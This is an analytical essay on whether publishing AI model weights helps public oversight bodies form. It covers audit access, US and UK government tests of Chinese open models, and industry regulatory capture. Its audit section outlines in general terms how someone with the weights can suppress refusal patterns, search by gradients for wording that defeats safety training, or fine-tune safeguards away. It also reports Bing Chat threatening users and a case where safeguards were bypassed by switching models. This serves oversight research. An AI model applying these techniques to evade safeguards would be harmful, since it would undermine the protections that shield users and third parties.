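# Open-weight and closed AI models: does openness help build governance institutions?

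## Open models, closed models and governance institutions

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and change it. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and everyone else uses it through an app or a paid connection. Most of the long debate over which is safer has been about how criminals or hostile states might misuse a capable model that nobody can withdraw. A less familiar debate is about whether publishing models helps or hinders the development of public bodies and rules that might govern AI, many of which are new or do not exist yet. Some people think publishing models matters less to this than both sides suppose.

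### What weights are

A language model is a very large calculation. It converts text into numbers, combines them through many layers with its own numbers, called weights, and predicts the next piece of text. A large model has billions of weights. To set them, the developer trains the model on huge quantities of text, while a procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to make the predictions more accurate. After training, the weights are stored in files that are easy to copy. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law-review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, compares a model's code to a building's blueprint and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms.

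A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can log a user's requests, refuse them, filter the answers, replace the model with a new version or close the account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without any of those controls. They can work offline, keep sensitive data on site and record what happens inside the model, which some research on how models work requires and a chat window does not allow. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of extra examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a language that its developer neglected, but it can also remove the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even well-meant fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes weakens that safety training.

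Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, treats this as the defining fact about open-weight release. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only those users who choose to install it.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and skilled staff to run, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, so some institutions that can download a model may be unable to use it. The weights also contain no record of how people use the model, so an official could not learn from them how many people take medical advice from it. Nobel and colleagues examined ten well-known models, six of them with public weights, and found no public audit logs or ongoing performance figures for any of the ten.

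### From hosted service to fully open model

There are several levels of openness between fully closed and fully open models. A hosted service such as Anthropic's Claude is at the closed end because its weights, code and training data are all private, although Anthropic does publish Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. A developer can also keep the weights private but give chosen outsiders more access than ordinary customers have. This is usually called structured access, and one example is the access a government laboratory gets to test a model before its launch.

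OpenAI, which had long advocated the closed approach, published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The OECD's article *AI openness* treats that release as a sign that the industry was moving toward open weights. By its count, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025 were open-weight. Public weights can still carry legal restrictions. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, and it prohibits certain uses.

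A fully open model comes with its training data, code and documentation as well as its weights. The newest example is Olmicro, a set of five small models that Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the training data and code, the evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can therefore study when an ability appears or restart training from a checkpoint. The largest model has 2.7 billion parameters and is meant for people with modest hardware. Ai2 had released a larger family on similar terms a year earlier, and according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, users can trace that family back to its training data.

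The difference between open-weight and fully open models is large for anyone trying to check a developer's claims. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) sort models into three classes by what their producers publish. The lowest class requires the final weights, the model's design and light documentation. They concede that this is too little to confirm everything the producer asserts. An inspector with the weights can test what a model does, but needs the training data to check whether the developer trained it on the questions used to test it. Developers and journalists nonetheless call most open-weight models "open source", which suggests more disclosure than there is.

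### What counts as a governance institution

In this debate, a governance institution is a body or set of rules that can constrain how people build or use AI and that outlasts any one decision or official. Economists often use "institution" more broadly, for any settled social rule, including customs. In that sense, the habit of publishing weights would itself be an institution, so openness would help build institutions almost by definition.

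The narrower definition excludes some things that resemble institutions. A legislature's ban on one use of AI may bind everybody, but it is a single decision, and if the technology changes in ways the ban doesn't cover, the gap remains until somebody amends the text. An institution continues to make decisions, as do an agency that revises the ban, inspectors who enforce it and a court that hears appeals. A statute may create an institution, and a substantial body of law backed by courts, such as liability for faulty products, can amount to one. A company policy doesn't qualify because the company it binds can rewrite it. A norm doesn't qualify because only the disapproval of peers enforces it. The badges that White and colleagues propose for open models work like norms. Producers classify their own releases, other people may dispute the label, and the penalty for a false one is a damaged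 reputation.

Britain's AI Security Institute meets only part of the definition above, because it lasts and produces knowledge but someone else has to impose constraints. It was founded in November 2023 and has worked under at least three prime ministers, so it has outlived the officials it first served. Governments also use its findings. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a minister's statement to Parliament, cites its finding that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. However, its directors' letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) appears under a description of the institute as a research organisation inside a government department, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance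 Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It depends on companies' goodwill, and they think its access has come under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

A developer's own release policy is further from being a governance institution. The framework by Tse and colleagues is a serious example, written by staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer, with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It has six stages, from identifying a release's risks to governing them, and sets more cautious triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that followed it faithfully might behave very well, but nobody outside the company could make it do so, and this seems to be true of release decisions generally. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and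 colleagues, 2024) observed that a small number of for-profit companies had made most of these decisions, through a largely private weighing of commercial incentives and emerging norms. A release policy could become part of an institution if a law made its promises enforceable.

The rules of a hosting platform are the hardest case, but it seems fair to call them a weak private institution. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, can take a model down or make people accept terms before they download it. Those rules bind thousands of uploaders who did not write them, so they are closer to an institution than a developer's promise to itself is. But they apply only on that site, so a banned model can reappear on another one, and a single company can change them. Their strength also depends on how much the platform chooses to require. White and colleagues cite a count in which about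 65 percent of the models on the site had no licence.

### Six needs

There is no standard list of what a governance institution needs to do its job. The six needs below are a working list for sorting arguments about openness, and others might reasonably divide them differently.

| Need | What it means | Example from a familiar regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Officials can find out what the technology does | US Federal Reserve examiners read a bank's loan files as well as its published accounts |
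| Capacity | They have the staff, money and equipment to act on what they know | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant |
| Independence | Those they oversee do not steer them | Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration generally may not own shares in drug companies |
| Someone to hold responsible | An order has an addressee who can carry it out | The US road-safety agency can order a carmaker to recall a faulty model |
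| Time | Officials can act before the harm is done or the practice is fixed | A new medicine stays off the European market while the European Medicines Agency assesses it |
| Legal authority | The law lets them compel, forbid or punish | The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 |

Losing the third of these to industry is called regulatory capture, in which the companies being overseen come to steer the rules or the agency toward their own interests.

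Governance institutions need both expertise and enforcement power, but an institution can have one without the other. In American air safety, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes with great skill and independence and issues recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. The Federal Aviation Administration handles enforcement. Britain's AI Security Institute resembles the Safety Board, but Britain has no equivalent of the Aviation Administration for AI. An argument that openness "helps governance" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which need openness would meet. It is easy to see how published weights could add to an agency's knowledge, but much harder to see how they could give it legal authority.

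### Necessary, sufficient and merely helpful

Much of the debate depends on the difference between necessary, helpful and sufficient conditions, which people tend to confuse. Flour is necessary for baking a loaf of bread because the loaf can't be made without it, but flour alone is not enough. An electric mixer is merely helpful, since it makes the job quicker but bakers managed for thousands of years without one. A sufficient condition brings about the result with no further help. If the aim is just to have bread in the house, being given a loaf is sufficient but not necessary, because one could bake instead.

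Claims that openness is necessary, sufficient or helpful for building governance institutions need different kinds of evidence. A single effective AI regulator that developed around closed models would show that openness is not strictly necessary, and a single case of openness without effective institutions would show that it is not sufficient. No single case can refute the claim that openness is helpful. Testing that claim requires comparing places or periods that differ in openness but are otherwise alike, and clean comparisons are scarce because AI institutions are few and young. The argument therefore rests mostly on reasoning about mechanisms, along with cases from other industries.

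### The three positions

The optimistic view is that openness helps institutions form because outsiders can learn what a model does by working with it, officials can test it without its maker's permission, and large companies lose some of their power to delay. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) includes regulators' need for tools to assess large AI systems among its reasons for openness. White and colleagues say that openness makes models easier to oversee and govern, but give this one line in a list of benefits and no supporting argument. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models pushes their spread into settings that nobody supervises. Gomes also wants an international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, which suggests that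 even a defender of openness does not expect openness alone to produce the institution.

The opposing view is that openness slows institutions down or leaves them without a way to exercise control. A rule needs a control point, meaning a place in the making or use of a model where somebody can enforce it. With a closed model, the obvious control point is the developer. Publishing the weights spreads that control among everyone who has a copy. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight models can spread beyond any central point that can take accountability, and this concession is somewhat more credible because Z.AI releases open models. The same framework also credits open release with extending oversight to regulators and civil society. These claims are compatible, since an institution could gain knowledge while losing someone to hold responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global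 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that open weights spread power and help safety research, but that their risks are fundamentally hard to manage. It also puts the best open-weight models only months behind the closed ones, so the disagreement is about capable systems.

A third group holds that openness is necessary but not sufficient. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls openness "the entry condition" for models that a community governs together, which also require collective control of the data, computing power, documentation and energy behind them. Nobel and colleagues apply the same logic to openness itself, holding that releasing weights under a permissive licence is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be truly open. Bateman and colleagues agree that releasing weights will not always be sufficient for the benefits that people seek from openness,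 but they hold that it will not always be necessary either.

These writers discuss different results: a commons, an open model and a set of benefits. None of them shows that a public regulator needs open weights to exist or work. Applying the formula to governance institutions in general requires a separate argument, and openness may instead depend on those institutions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that, because governance is trailing behind capability, developers should release weights in tiers as they demonstrate safety. Under that proposal, a body able to judge whether developers have demonstrated safety would have to exist before the weights are released.

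## Whether open weights give public overseers knowledge and skill

The optimistic case for openness is most concrete where it concerns inspection. It has four steps:

1. Public overseers need knowledge of AI models that does not come from the companies they oversee.
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can examine it without the developer's permission.
3. Examining open models trains staff and produces methods that overseers can later use on other models, including closed ones.
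4. Open weights therefore add to an institution's knowledge and its capacity.

Few people dispute that public overseers need independent knowledge. It is unclear how much they can learn from weights alone, and how much of that applies to closed models, which are usually the strongest.

### What an auditor can do with the weights

The main source for the technical side of the argument is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which argued that outside auditors were getting too little access to do their job. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, as any customer could. White-box access adds the weights, the ability to fine-tune, and a view of the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while handling a request. As far as the public knew in early 2024, developers of leading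 closed models had given outside auditors only black-box access and some documentation.

Suppose an auditor uses a hosted service to test whether a model could help someone write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The auditor asks for an exploit, rephrases the request a few hundred times, and gets only refusals. The auditor cannot tell whether these come from the model or from a separate filter that the provider has put in front of it. The refusals also don't show whether the model is able to write an exploit. If a retest a month later gives a different result, the provider may have changed the model.

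An auditor with the weights can run the model without any filter, so any remaining refusals must come from the model itself. The auditor can then record the activations during harmful and harmless requests and look for a pattern that accompanies refusal. If there is one, the auditor can suppress it and see whether the model writes a competent exploit. The auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would alter the chance of a given output. A program can use these to search for wording that defeats the safety training, whereas a black-box tester would have to guess. Fine-tuning on a few examples may reveal an ability that prompting did not. Because the weights file never changes, another laboratory can rerun the same questions with the same settings years later, although differences between chips may still alter an occasional answer.

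The table follows the classification that Casper and colleagues use.

| What the auditor wants to know | With a hosted service only | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| How the model scores on a set of questions | Yes | Yes |
| Which inputs defeat its safety training | By trial and error | By directed search |
| Whether it has an ability that prompting does not bring out | No | Often, by fine-tuning |
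| What happens inside it when it answers | No | In part |
| What data the developer trained it on | No | No |
| How the developer tested it and who uses it | No | No |

Casper and colleagues give further reasons to distrust tests that look only at a model's outputs. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. This last problem seems the most serious for a public overseer, which cannot assume that every company will act in good faith.

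In partial reply, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that black-box tests reflect how a system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The point about practice is fair, since the public uses a product with filters and standing instructions, which differs slightly from the bare model. But the paper leaves open when an audit needs more than the minimum, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest.

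Neither paper argues for publishing weights. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access and discuss ways to provide it securely, such as an interface that lets an auditor run any procedure on a model but not copy it. Unlike these arrangements, publishing the weights prevents the developer from turning an auditor away.

### American tests of Chinese models

The clearest case of a public body using that freedom is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory. Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. CAISI released another, on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic, which competes with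 Z.ai.

CAISI's (2026) test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, shows how these evaluations work. CAISI ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to make sure that a poor result would not simply reflect a set-up mistake. Then it gave the model nine tests in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. It had fixed the list in advance, so it could not choose tests by their results. Two of the nine used non-public questions.

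To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, with models in place of students. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results at once, then converts ability into points. An additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

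By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. The model scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on three public mathematics tests, but on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78. DeepSeek's training data may have included material from the public tests, or the model may be weaker at long practical tasks. Its low score on a set of public hacking challenges somewhat supports the second explanation, but the weights alone cannot settle the question. The results are still good evidence for the first step of the argument, because a government that had relied on the developer's figures would have misjudged the gap by about six months.

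CAISI went further in July with *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. They tested the model's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking (hidden instructions that make a model work for an attacker) and its safeguards against misuse. Z.ai had published no results on any of these. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits for no stated purpose.

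However, almost everything in these reports comes from reading the models' outputs. CAISI gave the same tests to closed American models through their paid connections. It did not fine-tune GLM-5.2 or test a version with the refusals removed, although it notes that outsiders can remove them and therefore calls its misuse results a lower bound. On this evidence, CAISI has used open weights to gain independence but has done little of the deeper inspection that Casper and colleagues had in mind. Its first DeepSeek evaluation, from 2025, contains a small exception. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that the models censored their answers even when they ran locally, which indicated that the censorship was in the weights rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's service.

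Independence still has practical value. By running its own copies, CAISI kept its private test questions off the developers' machines, where a company could have logged them and trained on them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, offers a rough comparison, because the American and British institutes tested it before its weights came out. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their hacking tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models. They may also have been short of time, since they published a week after the model's launch. They still learned a good deal from the hosted version, including that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt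 out of ten.

Publishing weights also lets several governments check the same model. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and likewise found it similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, though closer to the older Opus 4.5 on long ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). When separate institutes get similar results from identical files, outsiders have more reason to believe those results than if each institute had tested a hosted service that could change from week to week.

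An evaluator can be independent of a model's developer without being neutral. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. When NIST released the first DeepSeek evaluation, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The evaluation may still have been sound, and committing to the tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, is a sensible protection. But a reader in Beijing or Brussels could reasonably want someone else to repeat the work, which open weights make possible.

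### The NTIA report and what followed it

Two years before the GLM tests, another part of the Commerce Department had recommended similar monitoring. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, but it declined to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

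NTIA was more cautious about the benefits of openness than its report's reputation suggests. In the chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, it accepted that open weights could improve auditing and safety research, and that some research needs deeper access than closed models may offer. It added that published weights may achieve little alone, because the benefits also depend on training data, computing power, skilled people and research funding.

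The government has since built a fair amount of capacity to collect and evaluate evidence. NIST already had an AI Safety Institute, which Lutnick re-established as CAISI in June 2025 and which NIST calls CAISSI in its latest notices. According to NIST, the centre's work since then includes the evaluations of Chinese models, guidance on the statistics of testing, a study of how to monitor AI systems after deployment, and an agreement to help the government's purchasing agency test models before federal offices use them. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives someone attempting a task.

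This does not fully carry out NTIA's plan. NTIA's advice covered powerful open models from any country, but every open model that has been the main subject of a CAISI report is Chinese. TechRepublic traces that focus to President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, which requires federal testing of advanced Chinese AI. The Just Security article, which favours tougher measures against Chinese developers, still said in August 2026 that the government needed to build up its evidence on these models.

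The part of the plan about acting on evidence has advanced least. NIST's list includes no threshold at which a test result would lead to a restriction. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. The question NTIA had postponed was therefore still unresolved two years later. CAISI had by then measured the hacking ability of several open models in detail, but the measurements did not commit anyone in government to act.

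### Missing data and thin documentation

An overseer who has a model's weights still needs to know where the model came from, and developers often say little about that. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, the description a developer publishes alongside a model, but only 75.2 percent of the 500 included any field about safety, and only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy.

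Even the 75 percent figure may make developers' safety reporting look better than it is, because much of the study searched the cards for safety-related words, and a card can mention a danger without reporting a test for it. Chae and colleagues found many general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without an explanation of how anyone had checked or when the safeguards fail. The number of downloads explained less than one percent of the variation in how much governance information a card contained. The choices of individual developers mattered far more. Meta and Google, for example, write fuller cards than Alibaba does for its Qwen models. The European Union and California require some developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with more computing power than a set threshold.

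The cards also tend to leave out which older models were used to train a new one. Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older model produced, or use an older model to grade the new one's answers. The new model can pick up behaviours this way, including which topics it refuses to discuss. Chae and colleagues point out that without this information, users cannot tell whether a model's safety behaviour came from its developer or from another company's system.

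Thin documentation makes open weights more valuable to inspectors when a test can answer their questions. Z.ai published nothing about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, but CAISI found out anyway. Testing does not help with questions about the past, such as whether the developer trained on copyrighted books or ignored a warning from its own staff. Casper and colleagues place such matters under "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, data, internal test results and details of how the developer runs the model. In their classification, full white-box access includes none of these.

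CAISI ran into a small version of this problem when it wanted to test the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai's customers use. To save memory, companies often run a model with its weights rounded to fewer digits, which can affect its performance. CAISI chose a rounded version because that "seems to be" the one Z.ai serves, citing a third-party website. It warned that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. So a well-equipped government laboratory with a complete copy of the model still had to make an educated guess about the product most people would use.

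### From open models to stronger closed ones

The remaining step in the argument is that practice on open models prepares overseers for closed ones. This matters because the most capable models are mostly closed. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it estimated for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

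Some abilities appear in closed models first, and overseers cannot study them in open models until those catch up a few months later. The tests of Kimi K3 included 41 software flaws, and the most serious thing an attacker can do with such a flaw is run any program they like on the victim's machine. UK AISI and CAISI report that the leading closed models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. An agency that had studied only open models that July would have had no example of this behaviour, and might have underestimated how soon it would have to deal with it.

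Methods developed on open models carry over to closed ones better than findings do. CAISI used the same exploit-building test on GLM-5.2 and on closed American models, and it ran many of its tests with Inspect, free software from the British institute. Casper and colleagues note that academics historically developed most of their AI evaluation methods on models with openly available parameters and data, so today's auditors already benefit a good deal from openness. NTIA also thought that research on open models could apply to large models in general. The narrowing gap between open and closed models helps too, since a technique that works on this summer's open model has a reasonable chance of working on a closed model from the previous winter.

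An auditor who has learned to read activations cannot do so on a closed model through a chat window, so the skill is of little use there until the developer agrees to deeper access or a law requires it. Even CAISI's ordinary tests of American models depended on some cooperation from the developers. To measure full hacking ability, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get.

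It is hard to say whether public staff have learned from working with open models. CAISI has tested open and closed models side by side, so its reports cannot show how much its staff learned from the open ones. The published tests are also weak evidence about white-box skills, because they make little use of such skills.

Open models can also add to overseers' capacity more directly, as tools they use themselves. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. A public investigator could run into the same obstacle, and an agency that runs its own model would have a way around it.

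All of this requires hardware, though. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of the most advanced chips Nvidia sells. In 2024, NTIA reported that leading American universities each had hundreds of such chips, while Meta expected to own 350,000 by the end of the year. The institutes that published the tests described here belong to the United States, Britain and Japan. A regulator in a poorer country has the same right to download GLM-5.2, but without its own computing power or a public programme that lends it some, it would probably have to rely on what those institutes publish.

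## Whether large companies slow institutional change

Supporters of open models also hope to weaken the large companies that they believe obstruct new institutions. They argue that firms that profit from present arrangements have a motive to delay or weaken new public bodies and rules, and the money, expertise and access to do it. The first question is whether the companies do obstruct new institutions, and the second is whether open models weaken the companies.

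It is fairly easy to document that large companies have the motive and the means to slow institutional change, but much harder to show that their involvement delayed an institution or left it with fewer powers. Governments also have their own reasons to move slowly, such as fear of falling behind a rival country.

### Why companies might resist

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake usually organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a new AI inspectorate would cost five companies $100 million each and benefit 200 million people by $5 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million, so the inspectorate would be worth having. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write to a legislator over $5.

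George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulators in 1971. He took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers would tend to defeat unorganised consumers (ProMarket, 2021). He concluded that industries generally get the regulation they want and benefit most from it. This is the classic account of regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in his article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*).

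In Stigler's theory, firms often want regulation because it can keep competitors out, so it is not quite a theory of delay. If AI companies behaved that way, they might help create a regulator quickly, and the problem would be that it served them. Later scholars broadened the idea to include rules that are too weak or that never appear. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that no company sought and good laws that companies lobbied for.

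In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) present a model in which political elites may block new technology and institutions because change makes those elites easier to replace. Elites who face strong competition are unlikely to block change, and so are elites who are too entrenched to fear it. The elites who do block it are those in between, who have enough power to stop change but still fear being replaced.

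This fits AI companies only loosely, because they do not govern and are themselves introducing the new technology. If the comparison holds at all, it suggests that a company with a valuable but shaky lead would resist new institutions more than one whose position was safe. That hints at where to look for resistance, but it is not evidence that any has occurred.

### How companies exert influence

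Companies rarely publicise how they influence AI policy, so researchers have mostly had to ask people who see it happen. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewees reviewed a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

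| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their systems or release only flattering ones | 9 |
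| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for content, co-host events and cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund candidates or offer favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Disrupt or drag out formal processes | 1 |

These counts show which channels the experts considered important, not how much any channel changed policy, and the sample was small and not random. Procedural obstruction, the channel closest to literal delay, came up only once, when an interviewee suggested that companies might be slowing the work of technical standards bodies. Nobody said companies were trying to influence how governing bodies are set up. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. But hardly any AI rules existed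 in early 2024, so companies had little to obstruct.

When the experts described what capture might look like, most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

Industry lobbies on AI far more than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. In Brussels that year, industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

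Companies that publish their model weights can evidently have the same motive to weaken rules as companies that don't, which complicates the optimistic view of openness. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. An interviewee also described industry attempts to broaden the Act's exemption for open-source models. A company can thus use its openness to argue for exemption from regulation.

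Companies also control much of what officials know. Interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies would not say what was in their training data. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

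Research funding is a less direct channel of influence. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of computer-science academics had at some point worked for or received money from a big technology company. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues noted that companies can support researchers who already agree with them. If so, every researcher may be sincere while the field as a whole leans toward industry's view, and the lean would be hard to detect in any single paper.

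Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to map these practices more widely. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from a collection researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3 percent of the 75 that the team sampled from Reuters. Judging what counts as capture was also difficult. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 articles their labels had no mechanism in common until they discussed them.

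Birhane and colleagues' study is useful mainly as a catalogue of types of capture, because they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. One category covers governments that adopt the industry's arguments as their own. They describe German officials considering withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. A government that already believes regulation will reduce investment may need little lobbying, which makes it harder to say how much of a delay the companies caused.

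### Calls for more evidence

Asking for more evidence before acting is often reasonable, but Casper and colleagues argue that industries have long used such requests to delay regulation. In what they call the "deny and delay" playbook, an industry facing regulation promotes research that casts doubt on a risk, publicises the resulting disagreement, and then argues that the science is too unsettled to act on. They find this pattern in earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

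To show the resemblance, they print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and another from a 1990 paper that opposed action on climate change. The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI bill in California.

The quotations sound alike, but someone with honest doubts would use much the same words. The case against the tobacco companies was strong because their own researchers had linked smoking to cancer while the companies denied it in public. Showing that an AI company was doing the same would require evidence that its private findings contradicted its public position. Casper and colleagues themselves say the people calling for evidence-based AI policy are a varied group who often disagree.

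Casper and colleagues also make the more practical argument that companies know the most about their own systems, so a government that waits for good evidence before requiring any disclosure may wait a very long time. They therefore want the first AI rules to produce evidence, and they propose 15 objectives for such rules. This argument holds even if everyone who asks for more evidence is sincere.

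They also criticise a well-known article calling for science-based AI policy, because five of its seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the AI company World Labs. Where such an article appears matters less than whether readers can see who might gain from its advice. The seventeen later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations.

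*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments submitted to American agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal comment length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate.

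Businesses did not stand out for citing their own research either. Thirty-eight organisations made more than half of all the citations to a commenter's own work. Ten of them were businesses and thirteen were civil society groups.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture an agency through public comments alone, by burying it in technical material that only they understand. Companies could still be withholding information, since a company that kept its best data to itself would also cite little. Businesses may also leave some of the citing to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether any of these citations influenced regulators, partly because many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

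### Company rules in place of public ones

A company can make public rules look less urgent by writing its own. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do, and leading developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Some experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues worried that such announcements set the agenda for regulation, because officials start from what the companies already do. Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

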